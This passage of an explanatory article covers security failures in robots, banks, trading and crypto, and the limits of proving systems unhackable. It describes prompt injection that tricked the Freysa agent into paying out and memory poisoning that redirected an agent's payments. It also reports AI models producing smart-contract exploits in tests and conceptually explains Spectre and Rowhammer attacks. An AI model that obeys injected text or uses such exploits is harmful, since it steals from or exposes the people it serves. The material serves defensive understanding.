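In September 2025 researchers published a flaw that let anyone within Bluetooth range take full control of a robot from Unitree, a Chinese maker of robot dogs and humanoids. The robots used encryption, but the keys were built into the software, as TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* explains. Anyone who extracted the keys from one robot could use them on the others, so a correct key did not show that the sender was the owner.

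The flaw affected two models of robot dog and two models of humanoid robot. A compromised robot could search for others nearby and take them over, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw*. This common-mode failure can spread without an internet connection. TechRadar cautioned that the spread would depend on how owners had configured and updated their robots, and no outbreak is publicly known.

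The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May 2025, but the company stopped replying in July, Red Hot Cyber reports. After they went public, Unitree said its robots work offline by default and promised to improve how it manages permissions. In the meantime, one security expert advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and use an isolated Wi-Fi network, according to IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. The other researchers were worried about a British police force testing one of the affected robot dogs.

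At a hacking event in Shanghai, Chinese researchers took over a robot with a voice command and used it to infect a second robot that was offline, according to OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*. Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* reports that a journalist watched a researcher take control of a Unitree humanoid in about a minute and make it rush forward swinging its fist.

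In August 2026 another researcher disclosed new flaws in Unitree's G1 humanoid that could again let an attack spread over Bluetooth. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* notes that he had tested this on only two robots in one room. One flaw was in Unitree's cloud service, which did not properly check whether an account belonged to the robot's owner, so someone with a valid login could reach another person's robot. Unitree responded better this time and fixed the cloud service within about two months. But in *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, The Hacker News could not confirm that any software release had fixed the flaws in the robot itself.

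### Orders from a stolen account

Even a system without such flaws is vulnerable to stolen credentials. Suppose a thief tricks the manager of a warehouse's robots into giving up a password and approving a login. The thief's orders then carry valid tags, and no cryptographic check can distinguish them from the manager's, because the check shows only that the sender has access to the key. The intruders who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 also used stolen logins. No comparable attack on a fleet of robots is publicly known.

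Owners can make a key harder to steal by storing it in a physical device that never reveals it. But an attacker who has taken over the manager's computer can wait until the manager logs in and then send their own commands. Permissions that expire quickly limit how long the attacker can do this, and authentication records help investigators identify which account to shut down.

Software can also look for unusual orders, but false alarms are a problem. If a fleet receives 10,000 genuine orders a day and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff must review ten false alarms a day. If a thief attacks once a year, that is 3,650 false alarms for each real attack, and the software could still miss the attack if the thief chooses orders that look normal.

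Limits on what any command can do are more dependable than checks on who sent it, because they work without identifying the sender. Software can stop a robot from exceeding a safe speed near people, or a drone from entering an airport's airspace. These limits also restrict the real owner, who may have a good reason to exceed them in an emergency.

The limits only help if someone using the stolen account cannot change them. Owners should therefore reserve permission to change them for a separate account with its own key, and build the most important limits into hardware that no remote order can alter.

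## Financial systems: theft, false news and automated selling

Payment orders sent with a stolen login look genuine to a bank, just as commands sent with one look genuine to a robot. Other attackers try to stop a payment or trading service, corrupt the records of who owns what, or spread false information that misleads automated traders. The sums reported in headlines are hard to compare unless these kinds of attack are considered separately. Stolen money may never be recovered, whereas shares that lose billions in value after a false news report can regain it within minutes.

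### Stealing money: Bangladesh Bank and Bybit

In February 2016 thieves tried to take $951 million from Bangladesh's central bank. They had broken into its network and obtained its logins for SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to send each other payment orders. On a Thursday evening, as the Bangladeshi weekend began, they sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 orders to pay money out of the central bank's account. Their malware disabled the printer that recorded each payment, which delayed the discovery.

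The New York Fed carried out five of the orders, worth $101 million. It stopped the others partly by luck. The address of the receiving branch in the Philippines contained the word "Jupiter", which also appeared on a sanctions list, so the orders went to staff for review. The thieves had misspelled "foundation" in one of the five, which led a bank handling the transfer to query it, and $20 million came back. The other $81 million reached the Philippines, where most of it disappeared through casinos.

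The thieves therefore got about 8.5% of what they tried to take. A limit on the account's total nightly payments to new recipients would have been a more dependable safeguard than relying on a spelling mistake. The attack hit ordinary payment software and involved no AI. American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over it in 2018.

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025 was much larger, at about $1.5 billion. Bybit required several people to approve any transfer from the wallet that held its reserves. The attackers broke into the computer of a developer at the company that supplied the wallet software, then altered the web page where Bybit's staff reviewed transfers. The page displayed a routine payment, but the transaction the staff signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. Requiring several approvals did not help, because all the approvers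 relied on the same page.

The FBI blamed North Korea. No bank could reverse the transfer, and two months later Bybit's chief executive said less than 4% of the money had been frozen. Bybit's customers were spared losses because the company borrowed and bought enough ether, the stolen currency, to replace its reserves within about three days.

### Stopping a service

In August 2020 attackers flooded the website of New Zealand's stock exchange with traffic, and trading stopped for part of the day on four days in a row. The trading system still worked, but the exchange halted it because companies publish their announcements on the website, and investors who could not read them would have been at a disadvantage. The stoppages ended after the exchange improved its traffic filtering and arranged another way to publish announcements.

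Payment systems can also fail without an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), cites failures at the Bank of England's main payment system in 2023 and at TARGET, the eurozone's equivalent, in February 2025. Both were technical faults that delayed payments for hours. An attacker who caused the same fault on purpose could time it to do more harm, or prevent the repair.

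### Corrupting records

Attackers have altered financial records mainly to steal. In February 2013 a gang broke into a company that processed prepaid debit cards and removed the withdrawal limits on a handful of accounts at a bank in Oman. Accomplices in 24 countries then used copies of the cards to withdraw $40 million in about ten hours. They needed some 36,000 withdrawals, averaging about $1,100 each, so the loss was limited by how quickly people could move between cash machines.

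An attack that corrupted a major bank's ledger to destroy trust in the bank would be more serious, but none is publicly known. It would be difficult to hide, because the bank's customers, its trading partners and the central bank all keep their own records, which should match the bank's. Recovery would also be difficult. If the changes began a month before anyone noticed, every backup from that month would contain them, so the bank would have to restore an older copy and re-enter a month of transactions from other sources.

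### False news: the Associated Press tweet

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by nearly 1% within about three minutes, cutting the companies' combined value by about $136 billion. The news agency and the White House quickly denied the story, and prices recovered within minutes. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported Syria's government, claimed responsibility.

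The $136 billion figure is the total fall in the value of all shares in the index. Most shareholders did not sell, so nobody took that amount. If, for example, investors sold $5 billion of shares during the dip, at an average of 0.5% below the earlier price, they would have lost $25 million to the buyers.

For traders, this was a false-data attack. Some trading programs scan news and social media for words such as "explosion" and sell within a fraction of a second. Others react only to falling prices. People sold too, and it is unclear how much of the fall each group caused.

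AI has made false reports easier to produce. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on social media, and the S&P 500 briefly fell about 0.3%. A less dramatic falsehood might also work against a machine-learning model. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (2022), Yong Xie and colleagues attacked models that predict share prices from tweets. Adding a slightly reworded copy of a real tweet caused significant losses in simulated trading.

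### How automated selling amplifies a shock

A false report can do more damage if the first sales trigger others. Many trading programs sell when prices fall, either to limit losses or because they predict a further fall. These sales lower prices further, which triggers more sales.

Suppose a share costs $100, it takes net sales of five million shares to lower the price by $1, and trading programs sell four million shares for every $1 fall. A false report prompts the first five million sales, and the price drops to $99. The programs then sell four million shares, which lowers it to $98.20. They respond to that 80-cent fall by selling another 3.2 million, which lowers it to $97.56, and so on. Each fall is 80% as large as the one before, so the price settles at $95, a total fall of $5 instead of the $1 that the false report would have caused without the programs.

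If programs sell *S* shares for each $1 fall in price, and sales of *D* shares lower the price by $1, the total fall is 1/(1 − *S*/*D*) times the first fall, as long as *S* is smaller than *D*. But *D* can shrink in a panic because buyers withdraw. If *S* is four million and *D* drops from five million to four million, each fall is as large as the last, and the price keeps falling until the programs have nothing left to sell or new buyers arrive.

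A trading halt breaks this loop. Suppose the exchange stops trading once the price has fallen by more than $2. That happens at $97.56, when the programs are about to sell another 2.56 million shares. During the halt, the programs have no new prices to react to, and people have time to find out that the report was false. The exchange then collects buy and sell orders and reopens at the single price that best matches them. If the sellers have cancelled their orders and buyers have returned, that price could be close to $100.

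If the news is true, the halt only delays the fall. It can also make the fall steeper, because traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market twice in the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended it.

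American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. They also pause trading in individual shares whose prices move too far too quickly. The 1% fall in 2013 was far too small to trigger a market-wide halt, and the quick denials ended it instead.

### The flash crash and Knight Capital

The best-known episode of automated selling, which began without false news, took place on 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9% from the previous day's close, mostly within a few minutes, and recovered most of the loss within about 20 minutes.

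American regulators traced the crash to an investment firm that was selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500. Its program was set to target 9% of trading volume, regardless of price. When high-speed traders began passing the contracts back and forth between themselves, volume rose, so the program sold faster. Buyers withdrew and prices collapsed. The futures exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds, after which buyers returned and prices began to recover.

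Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, manipulated the market that day, but he probably did not cause the crash by himself. He had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made it look as if more people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The American authorities said he had contributed to the crash, but regulators did not mention him in their original report, and some economists doubt that his orders made much difference.

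The American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million by accident on 1 August 2012. It had installed new software on seven of its eight servers for handling customers' orders but missed the last one. On that server, an instruction meant for the new program activated an old one, which sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes because it did not register that customers' orders had already been filled. The firm survived only with emergency funding from investors, and a competitor soon took it over.

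A limit on the total value of Knight's open trades could have stopped the program within minutes and would work equally well against an intruder.

### When many firms act alike

When traders use different models, their trades partly cancel out. In the example above, the four million shares sold for each $1 fall might be the net result of some programs selling six million while others, which judge the price too low, buy two million. If the buyers switch to the sellers' model, they stop buying, and net sales rise to at least six million. That is more than the five million needed to lower the price by another $1, so each fall is larger than the last. A shared model also means that an attacker needs to find only one input that misleads it.

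Sharing a cloud provider creates a different risk, because an outage could stop many firms from trading at once, including those that normally stand ready to buy. The market can then absorb fewer sales before the price drops, even if nobody is selling more than usual. This is a common-mode failure, like the one that stops a whole fleet of robotaxis.

Failures at shared suppliers have already disrupted financial firms. In January 2023 criminals locked the computers of ION, whose software many banks and brokers use to process derivatives trades, and some customers had to do this work by hand. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers worldwide, including at banks. The Bank of England said in November 2026 that recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services again showed the danger of relying on one provider, Milliken and Seers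 report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

There is much less evidence that shared AI models would cause a crash. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee had language models repeat classic experiments on herding, in which traders see some private information and also what others have done. The models copied other traders less than people had, though instructions to maximise profit could induce them to herd. This is somewhat reassuring about panics that spread by imitation, but less informative about the risk that models independently draw the same conclusion from the same false report.

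The Bank of England is testing this with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. Their Project Logos has AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, says in the speech *Agents of change* that the aim is to find out which features of the agents lead to herding. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, also worries that trading agents might collude, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. In an earlier speech, summarised in Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE speech monsters in the deep* (2024), he suggested that a neural network could learn to amplify a shock because doing so was profitable.

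For now, few financial firms give AI agents much freedom. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports a survey that British regulators published in October. Of the firms that answered in full, 80% used agents to support human decisions, about 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had given any agent broad autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of work. Breeden said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

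### AI agents that steal cryptocurrency in simulations

Researchers have measured AI's ability to steal money most directly with smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold cryptocurrency and transfer it automatically. Their code is usually public, an attacker can use a flaw to take money immediately, and researchers can test attacks on a copy of the blockchain without taking real funds.

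In December 2025 Anthropic published a test of ten AI models on 405 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Together, the models produced working attacks on 207 of them, stealing a simulated $550 million. Many of the real attacks were public before the models' training ended, so the models may have learned about them. The best three models still took a simulated $4.6 million from contracts that attackers had exploited only after their training ended.

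The researchers then gave two models 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, which together were worth $3,694. In one contract, a function that should only have calculated a user's rewards could also change balances, so an attacker could use it to create tokens and sell them. Running one of the models, GPT-5, on all the contracts cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218. This small profit showed that automated theft could already pay for itself. A real attacker independently exploited one of the two flaws a few days after the model had found it.

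OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released a similar test, EVMbench, in February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at about 72% of the attacks, compared with about 32% for GPT-5, which was six months older. Both tests covered only flaws in code, so neither measured attacks like the Bybit theft, in which the thieves got in through a developer's computer and a misleading web page.

### Attacks on agents that hold money

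AI agents that can make payments are also targets. In a game in November 2024, the developers of an agent called Freysa gave it a pot of cryptocurrency, instructed it never to pay the money out, and charged the public to try to make it pay. After 481 failed attempts, someone won about $47,000 by telling it that its payout function was for receiving money.

In March 2025 an intruder stole about $106,000 from another cryptocurrency agent, AIXBT, by breaking into the dashboard that controlled it. This was an ordinary takeover, which better judgement by the model might not have prevented. Researchers at Princeton demonstrated a less obvious method the same year. They planted false entries in an agent's stored memory, so that a later, innocent request sent money to the attacker. This is a delayed form of prompt injection, and the user making the request may see nothing suspicious.

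Most people still use AI agents only for recommendations and approve purchases themselves, according to Breeden, but technology and payment companies are working to automate this last step. A bank will then need to know whose agent is making a payment and what its owner has allowed. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, fears banks may be unable to confirm this. He also warned that genuine agents could speed up a bank run by moving their owners' deposits at the first sign of trouble. Identity checks would not help, because the owners would have authorised every payment.

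### What regulators said in 2026

Financial regulators are more worried about AI that breaks into banks than about AI that trades. In *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, called cyber risk the "most immediate concern" about the newest models. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, wrote that many countries have no procedures for managing the release of such models, according to Hindustan Times' *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability*.

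Regulators reacted strongly to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but released only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, it became the first model to take over a simulated corporate network from start to finish. *A Mythos moment?*, a BIS bulletin (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), estimates that such an attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 in computing, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models.

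These costs are per attempt. Mythos completed the test in three of ten attempts, so a full takeover would cost about $17,000 to $33,000 on average. The cheapest models may rarely or never succeed, and the simulated network had no staff defending it. Even so, tens of thousands of dollars is far less than the $81 million that thieves took from Bangladesh Bank.

Adrian and colleagues at the IMF argue that the main danger is the scale of attacks, more than any new kind of attack. If AI finds a flaw in software that hundreds of banks use, attackers could hit many of them before they install the fix. Several banks would then need help at once. According to Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats* (2026), the IMF's analysis suggests that extreme losses could leave banks short of funding and raise doubts about their solvency. Whether defenders can find and fix such flaws before attackers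 use them is an open question.

Regulators therefore want banks to prepare for attacks that succeed. Bailey called on banks to be able to restore important systems from "bare metal", meaning empty machines, in case an attacker has corrupted everything installed. Breeden asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic services during a disruption, as Ukrainian banks have arranged to do in wartime. The European Central Bank told eurozone banks to submit plans for dealing with the new models by 31 October.

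The proposals for AI trading are less developed. Breeden raised the possibility of a market-wide "kill switch" that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a crash. Existing trading halts do part of this, because they respond to prices whether the sellers are people, simple programs or learned models. A switch aimed at AI would also have to identify which orders came from the faulty models.

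The European Union has gone furthest in regulating shared suppliers. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force since January 2025, requires banks, exchanges and insurers to manage technology risks, test their systems and report serious incidents. It also lets European supervisors inspect the technology companies that the financial sector depends on most. In November 2025 they named 19 such companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Financial firms must assess the risk of relying too heavily on one supplier, but the law does not limit how many firms can rely on the same one.

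## What "unhackable" means and why it is hard to guarantee

Regulators who tell banks to prepare for successful attacks assume that no defence will stop every attacker. Whether anything can be unhackable depends on what the word means. The computer scientist Fred Schneider, quoted in a Microsoft talk (2016), set the highest standard by saying that a secure system "must defend against all possible attacks, including those unknown to the defender". Nobody can confirm that a system meets this standard, because it includes attacks that no one has thought of yet.

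It is more useful to call a system unhackable if no attacker within a stated threat model can make it violate a stated property. For a grid battery, the property might be that it never discharges at more than 50 megawatts, and the threat model might include anyone who can send it messages over the internet but cannot touch the equipment. A battery that meets this definition may still be easy to hack in other ways. The same attacker could cost the owner money by sending a false price forecast, and a contractor with a key to the cabinet might be able to remove the limit.

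Designers have to state both the threat model and the security property precisely. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) recommends threat models so complete that anyone who thinks of a new threat can look up whether it is in scope. Properties can be just as hard to define. Amazon offers a tool that proves a customer's data is not public, and according to Dark Reading, its documentation needs a section full of caveats to define "public".

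### Bug-free, unhacked and too costly to hack

An unhackable system can still have bugs. If a battery controller misspells words on its display, that bug does not help anyone exceed the 50-megawatt limit. A program can also do everything in its specification and still be insecure because the specification left something out. In 2018 Google released an Android tool for cropping images. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) recounts that researchers discovered five years later that the part cropped out stayed in the file, so someone who had cropped a card number out of a picture might have shared the number anyway.

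A system may have gone unhacked only because no capable attacker has tried. Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. Böhme (2025) argues in *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All* that a product with many published flaws may be safer than one with none, because people have searched it and the maker has fixed what they found.

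Many engineers aim to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. In an abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026), a conference on provably secure software, Martin Dehnel-Wild of the software company Kry10 calls security an economic argument rather than a quest for perfection. Cost is easier to measure than security. If a company offers $100,000 for a working attack and receives none, an attack probably costs more than that to develop. But the cost depends on the attacker's tools and can fall quickly. A government at war may also pay almost anything to black out an enemy's grid.

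### Exploits as unintended programs

An attacker who finds a flaw still has to turn it into something useful. In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, the security researcher Thomas Dullien describes this step as a kind of programming.

A developer intends to build a machine with certain states and ways of moving between them. The program imitates that machine on a general-purpose computer, which can be in vastly more states. A flaw may put the computer into a state that corresponds to nothing in the intended machine. The program keeps running and applies its normal operations to this "weird" state, so each new input has an effect the developer never planned. An attacker can then choose a series of inputs much as a programmer chooses instructions, and the series is an exploit if it violates a security property.

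This makes it hard to prove that a flaw is harmless, because the proof has to show that no program for an unfamiliar machine can do damage. Dullien lists several flaws that most experts considered useless to attackers until someone exploited them.

He also shows that a proof is sometimes possible. His example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 passwords, each with a secret. When someone sends a correct password, the server returns its secret and deletes both. The property to be proved is that attackers can do no better than guess, so *n* attempts succeed with a probability of at most *n*/2³². The threat model assumes a strong attacker, who may flip one bit of the server's memory at any moment, except in the few cells that represent the processor's registers.

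One of Dullien's two versions of the server stores the entries as a chain, in which each entry contains the memory address of the next. Flipping a bit in an address makes the server read from the wrong place, so that it treats one of the attacker's secrets as a password. When the attacker sends that value, the server deletes the wrong cells and overwrites the victim's password with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker then sends this number and receives the victim's secret. The server runs its instructions in the correct order throughout, so a defence that checks only their order would miss the attack.

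The other version searches a plain table from top to bottom, which is slower. Dullien proved that flipping a bit gives the attacker almost no advantage here, so the table version is unhackable for this property and this attacker. An attacker who can't flip bits could do as well by sending at most 10,000 extra messages, which would raise the chance of a correct guess by about two in a million.

### No tool can check every program

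Henry Rice proved in 1951 that no tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program can misbehave. Such a tool would make guarantees easy to obtain. His theorem applies to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program ever opens a certain breaker. To find out whether program *A* finishes on input *i*, an engineer could write a new program that runs *A* on *i* in a simulation with no access to the breaker, and then opens the breaker. The new program opens the breaker if and only if *A* finishes, so the engineer could use the checker's answer to tell whether *A* finishes. Since Turing proved that no procedure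 can always do this, the checker cannot exist. Similar reasoning works for any other non-trivial property.

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, reached a similar conclusion about programs that infect other programs. If a detector could always recognise a virus, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the result is "not a virus". The detector would be wrong whichever result it gave. Cohen added that someone can build a detector for any particular virus, and can also write a virus that evades any particular detector.

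Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real controller has a finite number of possible states, so a tool could in principle check them all, but a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, which is too many to check in practice.

Engineers, however, need a proof about only one program, and they can write that program to make the proof easier. Suppose the last step before any command reaches the battery's inverter caps the requested power at 50 megawatts. The checker then only has to confirm that no command can skip this step, whatever the trading software does. It will reject some safe programs that are written differently, which takes the engineers extra time but does not weaken the guarantee.

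Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, shows that a fixed verifier cannot prove a sufficiently complex case to be both safe and complex. Hasan concludes that AI faces a further limit, because no fixed verifier can certify every safe decision once the cases become complex enough. That conclusion is too strong, because the verifier might still prove that such a case is safe, which is all that a safety check requires.

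### More code, more flaws

Suppose programmers leave an average of one exploitable flaw in every 10,000 lines of code, though real rates vary widely. A system of 100 million lines would then have 10,000 flaws on average. If flaws occur independently, a program of 10,000 lines has a 37% chance of having none, while the larger system has practically no chance.

If testing then removes 99% of the flaws, the small program has a 99% chance of being free of them, but the large system still has about 100 left. To give the large system the same chance, its developers would have to remove all but one flaw in a million.

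Large programs such as web browsers stay vulnerable despite enormous effort to secure them. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2024, one person broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge. Böhme concludes that people should assume any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws.

Many real flaws share a cause, so defenders can prevent many of them at once. About 70% of the vulnerabilities in Chrome come from code whose behaviour the programming language leaves undefined, according to *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All*. These are mostly errors in handling memory, and newer languages prevent most of them automatically.

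A large system can also have many flaws and still be unhackable with respect to one property, as long as a small part of it enforces that property. A separate controller with a few hundred lines of code could enforce the 50-megawatt limit. The trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold, would then include the controller, its hardware and the tools used to build and check it, but not the millions of lines of trading and forecasting software.

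This approach works only if no command can bypass the small controller, and only for properties it can check. It can compare a number with 50, but it cannot check whether someone has falsified a price forecast. Small code is not automatically safe either. Both versions of Dullien's server are under 70 lines, and one is exploitable.

### Attacks from outside the model

A proof applies to a mathematical model of a system, but an attacker targets the real system. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) describes the essence of security engineering as dealing with an environment that actively tries to make the designers' assumptions false. Bridge designers also make assumptions, for example about the strongest wind, but they don't face an opponent looking for mistakes in those assumptions.

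One such mistake made billions of processors vulnerable to Spectre, an attack that Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Spectre Attacks*. To save time, a processor guesses what a program will do next and starts work early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results. Designers had assumed that this discarded work had no effect on security.

Suppose a program has a table of 16 public values, with a secret stored elsewhere in its memory. It checks that each request is for one of the 16 entries, then uses the value it finds to look something up in a second table. An attacker sends many valid requests, so that the processor predicts the next one will be valid too, and then requests the position outside the table where the secret is stored. Before the check is complete, the processor acts on its prediction, reads the secret and uses it to choose which of 256 locations in the second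 table to load. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, but the data it loaded stays in its cache, a small, fast memory. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 locations, and the fastest one reveals the secret.

The program's check was correct, and the program never output the secret. A proof that considers only the values a program computes remains valid, but it does not cover this leak. Böhme notes that Spectre broke the confidentiality guarantee of seL4, an operating-system core, in this way four years after the guarantee was proved. Spectre only reads data, so it could not directly make the battery exceed its limit, but it might reveal a key that lets the attacker send commands.

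Rowhammer, by contrast, can change data. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. Rapidly and repeatedly accessing one row can drain charge from a neighbouring row until some of its bits flip, so a program can alter memory it has no permission to change. *GPUHammer* (2025) extended the attack to the graphics processors that run many learned models, and used it to make a model less accurate. *GPUBreach* (2026) then used this attack to gain system-wide privileges.

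Chip makers have repeatedly added defences against Rowhammer, and attackers have repeatedly got past them. One defence tracks the busiest rows of memory and recharges their neighbours, but attackers overwhelmed it by also accessing many decoy rows. Another is error correction, which NVIDIA recommended for its graphics processors. It can repair one flipped bit in a small block of memory and detect two, but three can go undetected.

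In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) defeated error correction by accessing the rows next to their target far more often than the decoy rows. With error correction off, they caused up to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in *GPUHammer*. With it on, they could still gain unauthorised privileges on one NVIDIA GPU model. They also exploited double flips, because the processor took about ten milliseconds to stop after detecting one, during which their program could use the corrupted data.

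These attacks require the attacker to run a program on the same processor as the target, as customers of a cloud service sometimes can. A controller that runs only its owner's software is much harder to attack this way. But Dullien's proof for the table version covers only one flipped bit, so it guarantees nothing against an attacker who can flip thousands.

An attacker with stolen credentials can also get around a proof if the specification allows any command that carries a valid key. The 50-megawatt limit still holds, because it applies to every sender.

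An attacker may also compromise a system before the owner receives it. In 1984 Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, described how to do this with a compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. His malicious compiler added a back door whenever it translated the login program. It also added the malicious code to any new version of itself, so inspecting the source code of either program would reveal nothing.

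In 2024 someone using the name Jia Tan hid a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool that most Linux systems use, after spending about two years gaining the maintainer's trust. An engineer noticed that logins were taking half a second too long and discovered the back door before it had reached most users.

### Does extending the model ever end?

Designers can add each newly discovered attack to their model of what an attacker can do. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) describes a common model of the leaks that Spectre and similar attacks exploit. In this model, an attacker can see which way a program branches and which memory addresses it uses. If neither depends on a secret, an attacker learns nothing secret from them. But processor makers keep adding optimisations, and a new one may leak information in a way that the model omits.

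The tools used for the proof also have to be trustworthy. Someone can prove a compiler correct, but the proof relies on a proof checker, which runs on a computer that somebody else built. Böhme calls this an infinite regress of trust.

Nobody could know that a model covered every possible attack, because a complete model would look the same as one that omitted an attack nobody had discovered yet.

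The process can end in practice if the claim is narrower. Suppose the battery also has a fuse that melts if the current gets too high. A fuse runs no software, so an attacker on the internet cannot use Spectre, a stolen password or a malicious compiler to change it. The guarantee still assumes that the fuse was sound when it arrived and that nobody has replaced it, but the owner can test a sample of fuses and lock the cabinet.

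### Secure parts, insecure whole

Suppose two batteries share a power line with a limit of 100 megawatts, and engineers prove that neither will discharge at more than 60 megawatts. Both proofs are correct, but an attacker can still put 120 megawatts on the line by making both batteries discharge at 60 megawatts at the same time. Anjana Rajan of Atalanta described the general problem in a keynote abstract for the seL4 Summit, where she wrote that each component may behave exactly as proved while the system as a whole remains unpredictable.

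Permissions that are reasonable separately can also be unsafe together. An AI assistant in a control room might have permission to read confidential maintenance files and to publish outage notices, and an attacker could use prompt injection to make it publish the files. Dark Reading describes a similar gap in Amazon's tool, which did not detect a service that could use one role to read confidential data and another to write it to a public store.

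Even a correct program compiled by a correct compiler can be insecure. For example, a program may overwrite a password with zeros after using it, but the compiler may remove this step to save time because nothing reads the zeros afterwards. The program's output stays the same, which is all that compiler correctness usually requires, but the password remains in memory. Barthe explains that secrecy often requires that an attacker be unable to tell apart two runs that differ only in the secret. A compiler can break this property even if it preserves the output of every run.

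The remedy is to state the property for the whole system, then work out what each part must do to satisfy it. Limiting each battery to 50 megawatts would keep the line safe. The work grows quickly with the number of components, since ten have 45 pairs that might interact and 1,000 have 499,500. Software can do much of the checking, however. Barthe cites researchers who proved that an algorithm for finding conflicts between firewall rules is correct, then used it on policies with several hundred thousand rules.

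### One flaw against many layers

A contributor to Communications of the ACM argues that defenders who fix flaws one at a time have to find most or all of them, while an attacker needs only one. If a system has 100 entry points, and each independently has a 1% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, the chance that at least one contains such a flaw is 63%.

Layered defences reverse this, because an attacker has to get through every layer. If all 100 entry points lead to the same second defence, which also has an independent 1% chance of being exploitable, the chance that there is a route through both layers falls to about 0.6%. The benefit disappears if both layers share a flaw or a password.

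Dullien doubts that adding layers of defence always helps for long. If a layer blocks only one technique, an attacker may need to find a way around it only once and can then reuse that method. He prefers defences that detect a corrupted state and stop the program. But a battery or car also needs a safe way to stop.

Phone makers have had more encouraging results. For two decades they have added defences against "jailbreaks", which remove a phone's built-in restrictions. *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All* reports that a few years ago, anyone who could read and write the memory of the phone's operating-system core could jailbreak it, but that this access is now only the start of a year of work. Layers like these make attacks take more work, but they produce a guarantee only if at least one of them can enforce the property by itself, like the battery's 50-megawatt limit.

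### Which guarantees are possible

Of these difficulties, only attacks from outside the model make a guarantee impossible, and they rule out only a guarantee against every attack. Böhme quotes Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot, who hold that nobody can rigorously prove a real system invulnerable to all attacks. A proof can still cover a stated property and threat model, though it depends on its assumptions about the real machine.

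Rice's and Cohen's results rule out a checker that works for every program, but engineers do not need one. The size of modern software and the interactions between its parts limit how much engineers can prove in practice. Attackers need only one flaw, but this advantage matters less where a proof covers every input, because no input within the model can then violate the proven property.

A guarantee can also be too narrow to be useful. *Distributed Security* (2026) requires security goals to be meaningful as well as achievable. A battery disconnected and locked in a vault would be very secure, but it would earn nothing. The 50-megawatt limit is more useful, provided the grid can safely absorb that much power. However, it would not stop an attacker from discharging a thousand such batteries at once, so the fleet would also need a limit. A maximum power is also much easier to specify than what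 a learned model should recognise in a camera image.

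## Neural networks in the control loop: what can be guaranteed about them

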